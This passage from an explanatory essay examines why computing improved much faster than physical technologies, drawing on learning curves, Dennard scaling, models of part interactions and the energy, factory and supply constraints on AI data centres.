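Here c is unit cost, x is cumulative production, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, each doubling cuts cost by about 20%.

Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that the two laws coincide when production grows exponentially. If x = Ae^(gt), then Wright's law becomes c = BA^(−w)e^(−wgt). Cost then falls at a constant yearly rate, m = wg, as in the generalized Moore's law.

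*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies it studied. It tested Wright's law and Moore's law by fitting them to the early part of each technology's record and forecasting the rest. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

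Such data cannot show whether making more of something causes its cost to fall. Costs might fall over time anyway, or falling costs might raise demand and therefore production. The Second World War provides a better test, because governments expanded production for reasons unrelated to cost. Singh and colleagues cite a study of military products from that war in which growing production and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in cost.

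Suppose that Wright's law is entirely causal, the most favourable assumption for anyone who hopes to speed up a physical technology. Rockets then show how much more production that would take. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, collected data on more than 4,400 launches and found that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025. Each doubling of the total payload launched went with a 21.2% drop in cost, slightly more than the 20.2% they give for solar panels. But the trend line for launch costs falls by only 2.9% a year (the endpoints alone give 4.8%, because costs barely fell from the 1970s to the early 1990s). Solar panels became cheap much faster because their cumulative production grew far more.

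With this learning rate, w is 0.34. For launch costs to fall as fast as transistor counts rose, cumulative payload would have to double about every eight months, growing more than a billionfold over 20 years. Terzi and Nicoli expect progress to speed up, and their central forecast is $300 per kilogram by 2040. That rate, about 17% a year, would be unusually fast for transport but less than half the rate for processors.

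Adding digital technology might also make a technology improve faster. Benson and colleagues point out that telecommunications improved at 14.3% a year over wires and at 50.4% once it had become wireless and digital. This is encouraging for the conversion form, but the comparison is imperfect because the first series measures data rate per dollar and the second measures data rate alone. The product was also information in both cases. For freight, they assume that automation would add 4.3 percentage points to the yearly rate, bringing trucking to 4.9% and air freight to 9.8%. Even if they are right, automated freight would improve far more slowly than chips.

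### How far past trends can be trusted

The same-rate form also says that technologies which are slow now may soon be fast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to judge how likely that is if the future resembles the past. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock n. Shocks accumulate, because one that raises the cost this year also raises the starting point for every later year. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error of a forecast is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from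 error in estimating the trend.

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts made from past data, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once the model allowed for this, it matched the errors well. Beyond 11 years, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast, although fewer records are long enough to test that.

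Most of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data improved exponentially, but only a few improved quickly. Of 66 technologies, 53 became significantly cheaper. Five of these had continuous rates of 36% or more: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. None of the other 48, mostly chemicals, energy technologies and household goods, exceeded 12%. The remaining 13, including crude oil, petrol and refined sugar, showed no significant improvement. Nuclear electricity, also in this group, became more expensive. Coal, which Farmer and Lafond discuss separately, costs about the same after inflation as it did in 1890.

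For a typical slow technology whose cost falls by 3% a year, with 20 years of past data and the random variation normal at that rate, their formula gives a central forecast of a 1.8-fold improvement over the next 20 years. The 95% range runs from slightly worse than today to about four times better, so a 1,339-fold improvement is far outside it. The forecast assumes that future shocks will be like past ones. It is therefore strong evidence against the same-rate form, which relies on history, but much weaker evidence against the research form, which predicts a break with history.

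A technology's rate of improvement sometimes changes. According to Kevin Kelly's essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* in The Technium, IBM raised the density of hard disks by about 25% a year until 1991. Competition then pushed the rate to 60%, and later above 100%. Progress in spacecraft slowed instead. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) found that the working life of craft sent to other worlds had doubled every 7 years on average since 1959, but every 17 years for NASA's missions after 1990.

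### The Air Force's speed curves

Extrapolating trends in flight has produced both a famous success and a famous failure. According to Kelly, the research office of the US Air Force plotted aircraft speed records since the Wright brothers in 1953. The record had risen from 60 km/h in 1905 to 1,215 km/h. The planners extended the curve, which showed vehicles reaching orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon after. Most enthusiasts of the time did not expect a Moon landing before 2000. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

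The planners behind that forecast must have projected a growth rate that was itself rising. Between 1905 and 1953 the speed record rose by an average of 6.3% a year, and if exponential growth had continued at that rate, no vehicle would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, until around 2003. Rockets made it possible to reach that speed sooner, much as Kurzweil would expect when a new paradigm replaces an old one.

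The trend stopped for passengers, however. According to Smil's figures, intercontinental travel sped up from 35 km/h on an ocean liner in 1900 to 885 km/h on a Boeing 707 in 1958. The Boeing 787, designed half a century later, cruises only a few per cent faster. A forecast that extended the trend in 1958 would have had 58 years of good data behind it and predicted about 21,000 km/h by 2015, but it would have been wrong almost at once. Physics allows such speeds, since satellites move faster, but an airline has to sell tickets, while a speed record needs only one vehicle and a government willing to pay for it.

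### Physical ceilings

A serious objection to Smil's comparison is that several of his measures have physical limits, while the number of transistors on a chip had no limit in sight for decades. A power station cannot turn more than 100% of its heat into electricity, so one that started at 10% and improved at the rate of processors would hit that limit in just over six years. Light per watt also has an upper limit, and making steel from ore takes a minimum amount of energy.

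Progress in chips has also slowed, and *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that S-curves can describe it, so the contrast is not absolute. But the objection is fair for most of the period Smil covers.

Some physical technologies have improved much more slowly than processors even on measures with no thermodynamic limit. No law of thermodynamics sets a minimum price for a solar panel or for moving a tonne of freight, yet in the MIT data watts per dollar rose by 9.5% a year and rail freight per dollar by 1.9%. In lighting, Smil finds that light per watt from indoor lamps, which has a physical limit, rose by 2.6% a year. Triulzi and Magee give 4.5% a year for incandescent light per dollar, which has no such limit. That is nearly double Smil's rate but only about an eighth of the rate for processors. Physical limits could still explain part of the gap, because some of the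 MIT measures do have them. The energy in a kilogram of battery, for instance, depends on the chemistry of its materials.

Performance limits may explain why a technology improves slowly, and may make its engineers' progress more impressive, but they don't support the same-rate form. A power station close to its maximum efficiency still cannot improve as fast as a chip. Most technologies that people have measured do improve exponentially, so the first claim in the same-rate form holds with some exceptions. The second claim, that physical technology improves as fast as computing, does not hold, because computing's rate is rare outside information technology. Nothing in the historical trends suggests that physical technology is about to reach that rate.

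## Why computing improved faster than machines

Past trends show that computing's pace is rare, but they don't explain it. If money and determination were the cause, other industries could copy it. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who named Moore's law, said that the law "is really about people's belief system". Kevin Kelly, who quotes him in The Technium, replies that investors would gladly believe in solar cells that double in efficiency every two years, but nobody has managed to build them. The density of magnetic storage also began rising exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore published anything that could have inspired it.

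Money can change how fast a technology improves, as IBM showed with hard disks. But Basnet and Magee report that earlier work on 28 fields found no correlation between how fast a field improves and how many patents its inventors file. So most of the difference between chips and engines probably comes from the technologies themselves.

### What shrinking does

In 1967 Moore asked Mead how small a transistor could get. While working on the answer, Mead found that a chip's efficiency would rise with the cube of the reduction in size.

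Basnet and Magee derive a similar rule. Let s be the width of the smallest feature on a chip. The number of transistors that fit on a given area is proportional to 1/s², and their switching frequency is proportional to 1/s. Computations per second per unit of volume are therefore proportional to 1/s³, so halving the width gives eight times the performance. If engineers also make the layers thinner, the exponent is closer to four.

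A blast furnace improves by getting larger instead. Its capacity depends on its volume, s³, and its cost mainly on its surface area, s², so capacity per dollar is proportional to s. Doubling every dimension only doubles capacity per dollar. Data on real furnaces are consistent with this. When capacity doubles, cost rises by about 60%, so capacity per dollar improves 1.25-fold while each dimension grows 1.26-fold.

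For a combustion engine, Basnet and Magee assume that power grows with the cylinder's volume and heat loss with its surface area. Power per unit of volume is then a − b/s, where s is the cylinder's size and a and b are constants. It rises with size but can never exceed a. The model is crude because it omits other effects of size. For example, at a given piston speed, a smaller engine completes more strokes per second and so delivers more power for its volume. But this gain is only proportional to the reduction in size, whereas a chip's gain is proportional to the cube of the reduction.

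Moore used to joke that if airliners had improved like Intel's chips, one would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel, but would be the size of a shoebox. Chips could improve by shrinking because a smaller circuit can still add the same two numbers, whereas an aircraft has to stay large enough to carry its passengers.

### Dennard scaling and its end

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to fit more and faster transistors on a chip without overheating it. Their rule was to divide every dimension of the transistor and every voltage by the same factor, κ, and to multiply the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. They tested the rule by making a transistor five times smaller, which behaved almost exactly as they had predicted.

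The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains the effect on power. The power that a square millimetre of chip consumes is proportional to

(gates per unit area) × (capacitance per gate) × (clock frequency) × (voltage)²

A gate is a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation, and its capacitance measures how much charge it takes to switch it. Under Dennard's rule, shrinking transistors by a factor of κ multiplies the number of gates per unit area by κ², the capacitance of each gate by 1/κ, the switching frequency by κ and the square of the voltage by 1/κ². The product of these factors is 1, so power per unit area stays the same. In a typical generation of chips, κ was 1.4, so twice as many gates, each switching 1.4 times as fast, fitted on the same area and used no more power than before. Few engineers in other fields have been able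 to improve speed, density and energy use together by following one rule.

The 1974 paper pointed out a weakness in the rule. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even below that threshold. The leakage shrinks exponentially as the voltage drops further below the threshold, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. Lowering the threshold as transistors shrink therefore makes the leakage grow very quickly. According to figures in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts increases leakage about tenfold in a hot chip.

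This hardly mattered for a long time. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that chip makers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it roughly in step with feature size. At the 130-nanometre generation, in the early 2000s, the voltage almost stopped falling. Chips were already running hot because designers had been doubling clock frequency each generation instead of raising it 1.4-fold, and power density had risen about thirtyfold.

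If the voltage stays constant, the last term in the formula no longer shrinks, and each generation that follows the rest of the rule doubles the power density. Designers avoided this by giving up most of the gains in speed. Clock frequencies levelled off at around 4 GHz, and in 2004 Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) recounts. Designers also began to keep parts of a chip switched off at any moment, a practice that *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) calls "dark silicon".

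Designers kept improving computing by putting many processors on one chip, each slower than it might have been, and dividing the work among them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of each year's best chip at 16-bit arithmetic, which AI uses heavily, grew 68.7% a year. At that rate speed doubles every 1.32 years, only slightly slower than for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. The figure is for whole chips and isn't adjusted for price or power, and some of the gain comes from circuits built specially for multiplying matrices. Still, progress stayed fast after the rule that had first made it possible stopped holding, so shrinking cannot be the whole explanation. The new approach depended on being able to copy a working processor many times without redesigning it.

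### Parts that affect one another

Machines are much harder to extend by copying, because changing one part usually means changing others. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues worked out how much this slows progress.

Their model is easiest to follow for a product with a single part, whose cost, c, lies between 0 and 1. An inventor draws a new cost at random from that range and keeps it if it is lower. The probability of a lower draw is c, and the average saving when one comes up is c/2. The expected fall in cost per attempt is therefore c²/2. If t is the number of attempts, then

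dc/dt = −c²/2

and the solution is a cost that falls in proportion to 1/t. Improvement gets harder because a cheap part is difficult to beat.

Now suppose that changing a part also changes the cost of others, so that each attempt affects d parts, including the one the inventor meant to change. The inventor keeps the new version only if those d parts together become cheaper. For two parts, the pairs of new costs that add up to less than c fill a triangle, whose area is proportional to c². For three parts they fill a pyramid, whose volume is proportional to c³. In general, the probability of success is proportional to c^d and the saving to c. With a constant B,

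dc/dt = −Bc^(d+1)

Dividing both sides by c^(d+1) and integrating gives c^(−d) = Bdt + a constant. After many attempts, cost is therefore proportional to t^(−1/d).

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Attempts needed to cut it tenfold | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 29% |
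| 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 21% |
| 6 | 64 times | 1 million times | 11% |

If attempts rise in line with cumulative production, this is Wright's law, and a d of 3 gives the 20% fall per doubling that researchers often find. (The full model has another parameter for how hard it is to improve a single part, which the table sets to 1.)

The exponent does not depend on the total number of parts. A chip with billions of transistors can therefore improve faster than a motor with a few dozen parts, provided that changing one transistor does not affect the rest.

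In real products d, the number of parts affected by a change to one part, varies from part to part, which creates bottlenecks. An inventor can make a part cheaper by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it, so its long-run progress depends on which of these changes affects the fewest parts. The part for which this minimum is highest eventually dominates the cost of the whole product. If there is only one such part, progress comes in rare, large steps.

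### A formula for the rate of improvement

Basnet and Magee combine scaling and interaction in one formula:

K_J = (A_J / d_J) K

K_J is the continuous yearly rate at which technology J improves. A_J is its scaling exponent, taken as positive, which is 3 for chips and at most 1 for furnaces and engines. d_J is the number of parts that a typical change affects, as in McNerney's model. K is the yearly growth rate of the stock of inventive ideas, which all technologies share.

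Ideas combine to produce new ideas, so their number grows as e^(Kt), where t is now time in years. Because parts interact, the number of ideas that inventors can use in technology J grows only as the 1/d_J power of the total number. Each percentage gain in usable ideas changes the key dimension of the design by the same percentage, and performance varies as the A_J power of that dimension. Performance therefore grows as e^((A_J/d_J)Kt).

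In Basnet and Magee's basic simulation, each idea is paired with one other idea a year, and a quarter of the pairs produce a new idea. The stock of ideas then grows by one eighth a year, so K = ln(1.125) = 0.118. A technology with A = 3 and d = 1 improves by 3 × 0.118, or about 35% a year, while one with A = 1 and d = 3 improves by 0.118/3, or about 4%. These results are close to the measured rates for processors and electric motors, but the d values are illustrative, because nobody has counted the interactions in either technology. K also depends on an assumption, the one-in-four chance of success that Basnet and Magee chose.

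The formula is better at explaining why rates differ than at calculating any one rate. Basnet and Magee consider 6 a reasonable upper limit for d. If A ranges from 1 to 4 and d from 1 to 6, the formula predicts that the fastest technology improves 24 times as fast as the slowest, which is close to the factor of about 22 in their measured rates. But with K at 0.118, the highest rate the formula allows is 47%, and the measured rate for optical fibre was 65%.

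The test of the scaling exponent is very weak so far, because Basnet and Magee compared only chips and combustion engines. They tested the effect of interactions more broadly, across 27 fields, in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016). In each field's 100 most-cited patents, they counted six words that tend to appear when one part of a design causes trouble for another, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome". Fields with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for a little under a third of the variation.

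Aircraft had the highest count, followed by electric power transmission and flywheels, while CT scanners had the lowest. Electrical telecommunication was also among the five highest, so technologies that carry information do not always have simple designs. The main weakness is that the word count is only a rough measure of interactions. Inventors in an old, slow field may have more earlier designs to criticize, so slow progress could cause the high word count rather than result from it.

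### Machines that carry power

Neither model explains why machines should have more interactions than chips. Daniel Whitney, an engineer at MIT, considered this question when his sponsors at DARPA, the US military research agency, urged his group to design mechanical products the way the electronics industry designs chips. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2002) argues that this is impossible for machines that carry significant power. He thinks physics largely determines modularity, the degree to which engineers can design and change one part of a system without affecting the others.

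His comparison of design effort shows what is at stake. The figures date from the 1990s, and the last column multiplies people by years.

| Product | Parts | People | Years | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microprocessor | 3 million | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Car | 10,000 | 750–1,500 | 4 | 3,000–6,000 |
| Boeing 777 | 2.5–7.5 million | 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 |

The figure for the Boeing 777 leaves out several thousand people at subcontractors. Counting parts also exaggerates the contrast, since the microprocessor's three million parts are copies of a few types, but Whitney's argument rests on that repetition. Chip designers develop a small library of standard elements and verify each one at great expense. They can then connect millions of copies, confident that each will behave in the system as it did alone. Machine designers have such a library only for items like fasteners, valves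 and motors. They have to design most of the important parts for each product and test them separately, then together.

Computing improved faster than machines because a chip uses power only to represent information, while a machine such as a jet engine has to deliver power as its output. A 5-volt circuit can treat anything below 0.5 volts as 0 and anything above 4.5 as 1, so small errors disappear at every step. A jet engine's rotor has to balance to within about 0.01%, or the engine will destroy itself. Vibration, heat and fatigue can involve nearly as much power as the engine's useful work, and Whitney writes that designers often spend more time on such side effects than on the machine's main function.

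Connected machines also load one another, changing how each behaves. A logic element, by contrast, draws almost no power from the one before it, so designers can connect the two without changing how the first behaves. They achieve this with an enormous mismatch in impedance, a measure of how strongly a component resists the flow of power. If a turbine and a propeller had the same mismatch, Whitney calculates, the turbine would be as big as a house and the propeller as small as a cooling fan. Designers must instead match their impedances, which means designing the turbine and propeller together.

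Weight and size also limit how modular a machine can be. The housing of a car's automatic transmission, for example, holds oil, carries loads, keeps the gears aligned and reduces noise. Using a separate part for each job would make the transmission more modular, but also heavier and larger.

Whitney's argument bears on the conversion form, the claim that physical fields speed up as they turn into information technologies. He observes that electronics replaced many mechanical devices, including calculators and the moving heads of typewriters. In these devices only the information mattered, and power was incidental. Electronics have not replaced the machinery of cars, ships or aircraft, except in the parts that handle signals. An engine's digital controller can improve as fast as other electronics, but the pistons still have to turn the wheels.

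Whitney concedes that real chips are less modular than the ideal. Heat from crowded components can disrupt nearby ones, so designers still have to check the whole system. The end of Dennard scaling made this problem much worse. As chips carried more power, they developed some of the same difficulties as machines.

### Solar cells, batteries, motors and LEDs

Solar cells, like most chips, are usually made of silicon, yet their watts per dollar improved by only 9.5% a year. Kelly rejects the explanation engineers often give, that chemistry slows progress in solar cells and batteries, because making a chip is also a chemical process from start to finish. Scaling explains the difference better. A solar cell has to intercept sunlight, so a cell with half the area collects half the energy. Making it thinner saves silicon, but the savings don't come close to following a cube law.

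Interactions are less of a problem for solar, because adding a panel to a roof does not require redesigning the others. With A = 1 and d = 1, the formula gives 11.8% a year, fairly close to the measured rate. But Terzi and Nicoli report nearly the same learning rates for solar panels and rocket launches. In McNerney's model, this implies a similar d for both, even though a rocket's parts are surely more interdependent. Scaling and interactions also do not explain why solar production grew so much faster.

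A battery's energy per kilogram barely depends on its size, so the formula would predict almost no progress if s were size. The measured rate of progress was 7% a year, much of it from better materials. The formula fits only if s is some other design variable, and the more freely one can choose that variable, the less the formula explains. Interactions between components still clearly matter, because a new electrode material also has to work with the electrolyte around it without corroding.

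Electric motors fit the theory well. They have few parts and a simple purpose, yet their power per kilogram improved by only 3.1% a year. The current that produces the force also heats the windings. Getting more force from the same copper therefore creates more heat, so the insulation and cooling have to change too.

LEDs are the hardest case to explain because they produce light, not information, yet they improved as fast as processors, even if larger lamps account for part of the gain. Early LEDs were dim indicator lights, used for signalling, and needed very little power. Engineers could therefore raise the output a great deal before a lamp was bright enough to light a room, and by then removing heat had become a major part of the design. A technology can move from signalling to lighting only once, but LEDs show that a physical product can improve as fast as chips for several decades when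 it starts far below the power levels that limit other machines.

### Modular rockets and cars

McNerney and colleagues suggest that if interactions between components slow progress, engineers could try to design them out. SpaceX's rockets look like an example. The first stage of the Falcon 9 has nine engines of one type, so the company builds many copies and learns from each. The Falcon Heavy extended this copying to whole first stages, joining three side by side. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said in 2017 that this had been far harder than the company expected. The loads and airflow changed, and engineers had to redesign the middle stage to take the stress. The rocket first flew in 2018, about five years late.

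Some carmakers have moved away from modularity. Tesla now casts large sections of a car's underbody as single pieces, each replacing dozens of smaller parts. Whitney noted in 2002 that moulding and die casting were making mechanical parts more integrated. Fewer parts can mean a lighter and cheaper car, but a change to one corner of a casting may require a new mould for the whole piece.

Modularity is therefore most practical where extra weight and bulk do little harm, as in a solar farm or a bank of batteries on the ground. It could speed up progress in such physical technologies, but much less so in vehicles, which have to carry their own weight.

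### Simulation and AI-assisted design

Another reply is that computers could work through the interactions faster without removing them. Simulation lets engineers try thousands of designs without building them, but in the models above, interactions limit how much the extra attempts achieve. A thousand times as many attempts makes a product a thousand times better when d = 1, but only ten times better when d = 3.

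Suppose, generously, that simulations were perfectly accurate and the number of trials grew as fast as the performance of Nvidia's best chips, at a continuous rate of 52% a year. A machine with A = 1 and d = 3 would then improve a third as fast, or 17% a year. That rate would transform most industries, but the machine would still fall further behind the computers used to design it.

Real simulations are also less complete than this. Whitney complained in 2002 that engineering software usually dealt with one physical effect at a time, and that fatigue, cracking and corrosion can depend on details too small to model or even detect. Software has improved since. But cheaper computing had already been helping engineers for decades by 2002, and a single exponential still fits the record of combustion engines from 1896 to 2002 reasonably well.

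AI could choose design changes better, as well as try more of them. In McNerney and colleagues' model, the inventor draws every new cost at random, and they accept that an intelligent designer should do better. The exponent 1/d arises because d random changes rarely turn out well together. A designer who understood how the parts affect one another could choose all d changes at once to work together. The interactions would still exist, but they would take much less work to resolve. This is the best argument for expecting AI to speed up mechanical engineering because, if it is right, part of d reflects human ignorance rather than physics.

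Early examples suggest that software can help design both machines and chips, but that chip designs are easier to check. In 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 test-fired a small rocket engine that its software had designed from a specification and a contractor had 3D-printed in copper. The software relied on rules written by engineers, but it designed the engine's shape, cooling channels and injector together. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's chips. Engineers could use software to verify that the simplified circuit still performed the right calculation, while the rocket engine had to be tested on a stand. By 2026 AI agents could write and run engineering simulations with little supervision, which reduces the work of searching for designs in both fields, but the engine still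 has no equivalent of the circuit's logical check.

Basnet and Magee's formula gives a rough idea of how much AI could speed up progress. If AI eliminated the slowdown from interactions in a technology with A = 1 and d = 3, d would fall to 1 and the rate of improvement would triple from about 4% to 12% a year, still only a third of the 35% for chips. To reach 35%, AI would also have to triple K, the growth rate of ideas. If AI raised K alone, K would have to rise ninefold, and the world's stock of usable ideas would have to nearly triple every year. A higher K would also speed up chips, so the gap would remain.

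The formula cannot rule out such an increase in K, because K's value comes from the past pace of human invention. But the formula does separate what AI might change from what AI cannot. Better design could reduce the effort of matching a propeller to a turbine, but the propeller would still have to draw power from the turbine and withstand the resulting forces. To choose every part correctly the first time, AI would need to know those forces and how the materials respond to them over years of use. Engineers still learn much of this about effects such as fatigue and corrosion by building parts and waiting for them to fail.

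## The energy, factories and materials that computing itself needs

AI systems might one day design better engines, but they run on chips in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Making the chips, constructing the buildings and generating the electricity all require physical technology, so computing depends on some of the slow fields it is supposed to speed up. How much this matters depends partly on how much of computing's recent growth came from improving the technology and how much came from building more of it.

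### Better chips, more chips and better algorithms

The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You give this estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. In 2023 growth was about sixfold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

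A doubling every nine months, or growth of about 2.5 times a year, is twice as fast as the popular version of Moore's law, but most of it comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computing bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips, after inflation, rose by 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 36 to 66%. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 1.7 a year for higher spending. The two periods differ slightly, but the spending data show a similar growth rate. Buyers spent about $22 billion on the chips in the study in the first quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a rise of 76% a year. Almost all of the surge in 2023 came from spending, which grew nearly sixfold in a year while performance per dollar hardly changed.

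Growth in computing power can be divided similarly for individual sites and for one type of chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. Computing power has grown faster because chips do more with each watt. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 65% more of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second, with twice as much total computing power.

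| Measure | Total growth | From better chips | From more construction or spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power sold per quarter, yearly growth since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.5× (per dollar) | 1.7× (dollars) |
| Largest single site, yearly growth since mid-2024 | 3.3× | 1.4× (per watt) | 2.3× (watts) |
| Google's chips from Broadcom, growth in one quarter of 2026 | 2× | 1.2× (per chip) | 1.65× (chips) |

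Even in the "better chips" column, part of the gain comes from using more silicon, as it did in Moore's figures for 1975. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 for about 5.5 times the price, but it joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print.

Chip improvement plays a larger part in the growing capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents constantly move data between memory and processor, so they need fast memory and fast links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, counted all three and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from newer chips that suit agents better. Li expects the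 growth to slow.

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If chips improve by 49% a year, then even at the low end, better software, smaller models and thinner profit margins account for a factor of about six. However, these estimates cover only the cost of matching performance that models have already reached. The computing that developers use to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and they need physical equipment to supply it.

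### One data centre from order to operation

In June 2024 the developer Crusoe began building a data centre in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle to run for OpenAI. Epoch AI records no computing there at the end of June 2025. By late September the site had the equivalent of 130,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a unit of computing capacity. It had 250,000 by late December and 510,000 by May 2026. In November 2026 its computers could draw 824 megawatts. The site therefore took about 15 months to start computing and more than two years to approach full size.

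Each part of such a project has its own lead time. The figures below are rough and reflect what American buyers faced in 2025.

| Step | Typical lead time |
| --- | --- |
| Site and local permits | a few months to two years |
| Grid connection for a very large user | three to seven years in crowded regions |
| New large gas turbines | three to seven years |
| Small or rented gas turbines | a few months to two years |
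| Large transformers | two to three years |
| Buildings | one to two years |
| Cooling equipment | six months to a year |
| AI chips, with their memory and packaging | about a year |

If a developer starts every step at once, the project takes as long as the slowest one, so cutting the wait for chips from twelve months to six doesn't help while the site has no power. Developers usually respond by ordering early or finding a way around the slowest step.

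Permits, once a minor obstacle, have become a political one. Linford (2026) reported in *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* that nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centres. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, 70% of the data centre additions that companies plan in the US for 2028 are in 13 states, ten of which elected governors in November 2026.

Connecting to the grid often takes even longer. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's densest cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that large new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. Developers have responded by generating their own electricity. The Abilene site has its own gas plant of about 360 megawatts, and Latitude Media reports that Amazon and Meta are developing large gas plants beside their biggest data centres. But the few companies that make large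 turbines also have long waiting lists, so developers in a hurry use many small turbines, which burn more fuel for the same output.

Electricity from either source has to pass through transformers, which lower its voltage. Manufacturers build the large ones to order from copper and a special magnetic steel that few mills produce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Almost all of the power ends up as heat. Since the end of Dennard scaling, faster chips have generally run hotter, and the densest racks now need liquid cooling because air cannot carry the heat away quickly enough.

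Some builders have moved much faster than these figures suggest. According to OODA Loop, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, assembled the 300-megawatt Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days, helped by an empty appliance factory to put it in and mobile gas turbines. Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked needed 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power, though many of the dates were projections. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. In April 2026, more than a year after work began, that site had about half of the computing planned for July.

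According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computers at the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts by November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 was the second-largest site, at 946 megawatts. In January 2019, the most power-hungry AI supercomputer in Epoch AI's records needed 13 megawatts, so the record has risen 80-fold in under eight years. That growth required construction on a much larger scale, because a megawatt of transformers or gas turbines is not 80 times cheaper or better than it was in 2019.

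### The chip factory

Buildings and power plants have substitutes, but advanced chips can be made only in advanced chip factories, which have become much more expensive. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, budgeted $65 billion for its first three plants in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. That is nearly nine times the cost of the $2.5 billion plants that Moore called absurd in 1997, an increase of about 8% a year before adjusting for inflation.

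TSMC began building the first of the three in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. The engineering firm Exyte estimates that construction takes about 19 months on average in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, and installing and tuning the machines adds more time. A finished plant still takes several months to turn a blank wafer into chips, because each wafer goes through many hundreds of steps.

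Such delays make it hard to keep up with demand that doubles every nine months, and so would grow 16-fold in three years. Better chips would meet part of that demand, but spending that rises 1.7-fold a year would still grow about fivefold between the decision to build a plant and its first sale. A manufacturer has to commit tens of billions of dollars based on this forecast, and a plant that opens during a glut may never earn back its cost. Manufacturers are therefore sensibly cautious, which slows the whole industry.

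The factories also depend on very few suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features. It sold 44 of them in 2024, for roughly $200 million or more each. Each machine has over 100,000 parts, including mirrors that only Zeiss, in Germany, can make smooth enough. More spending on data centres therefore can't raise the number of advanced chips by much until TSMC, ASML and Zeiss expand production, and managers at each company have to be convinced that the demand will last.

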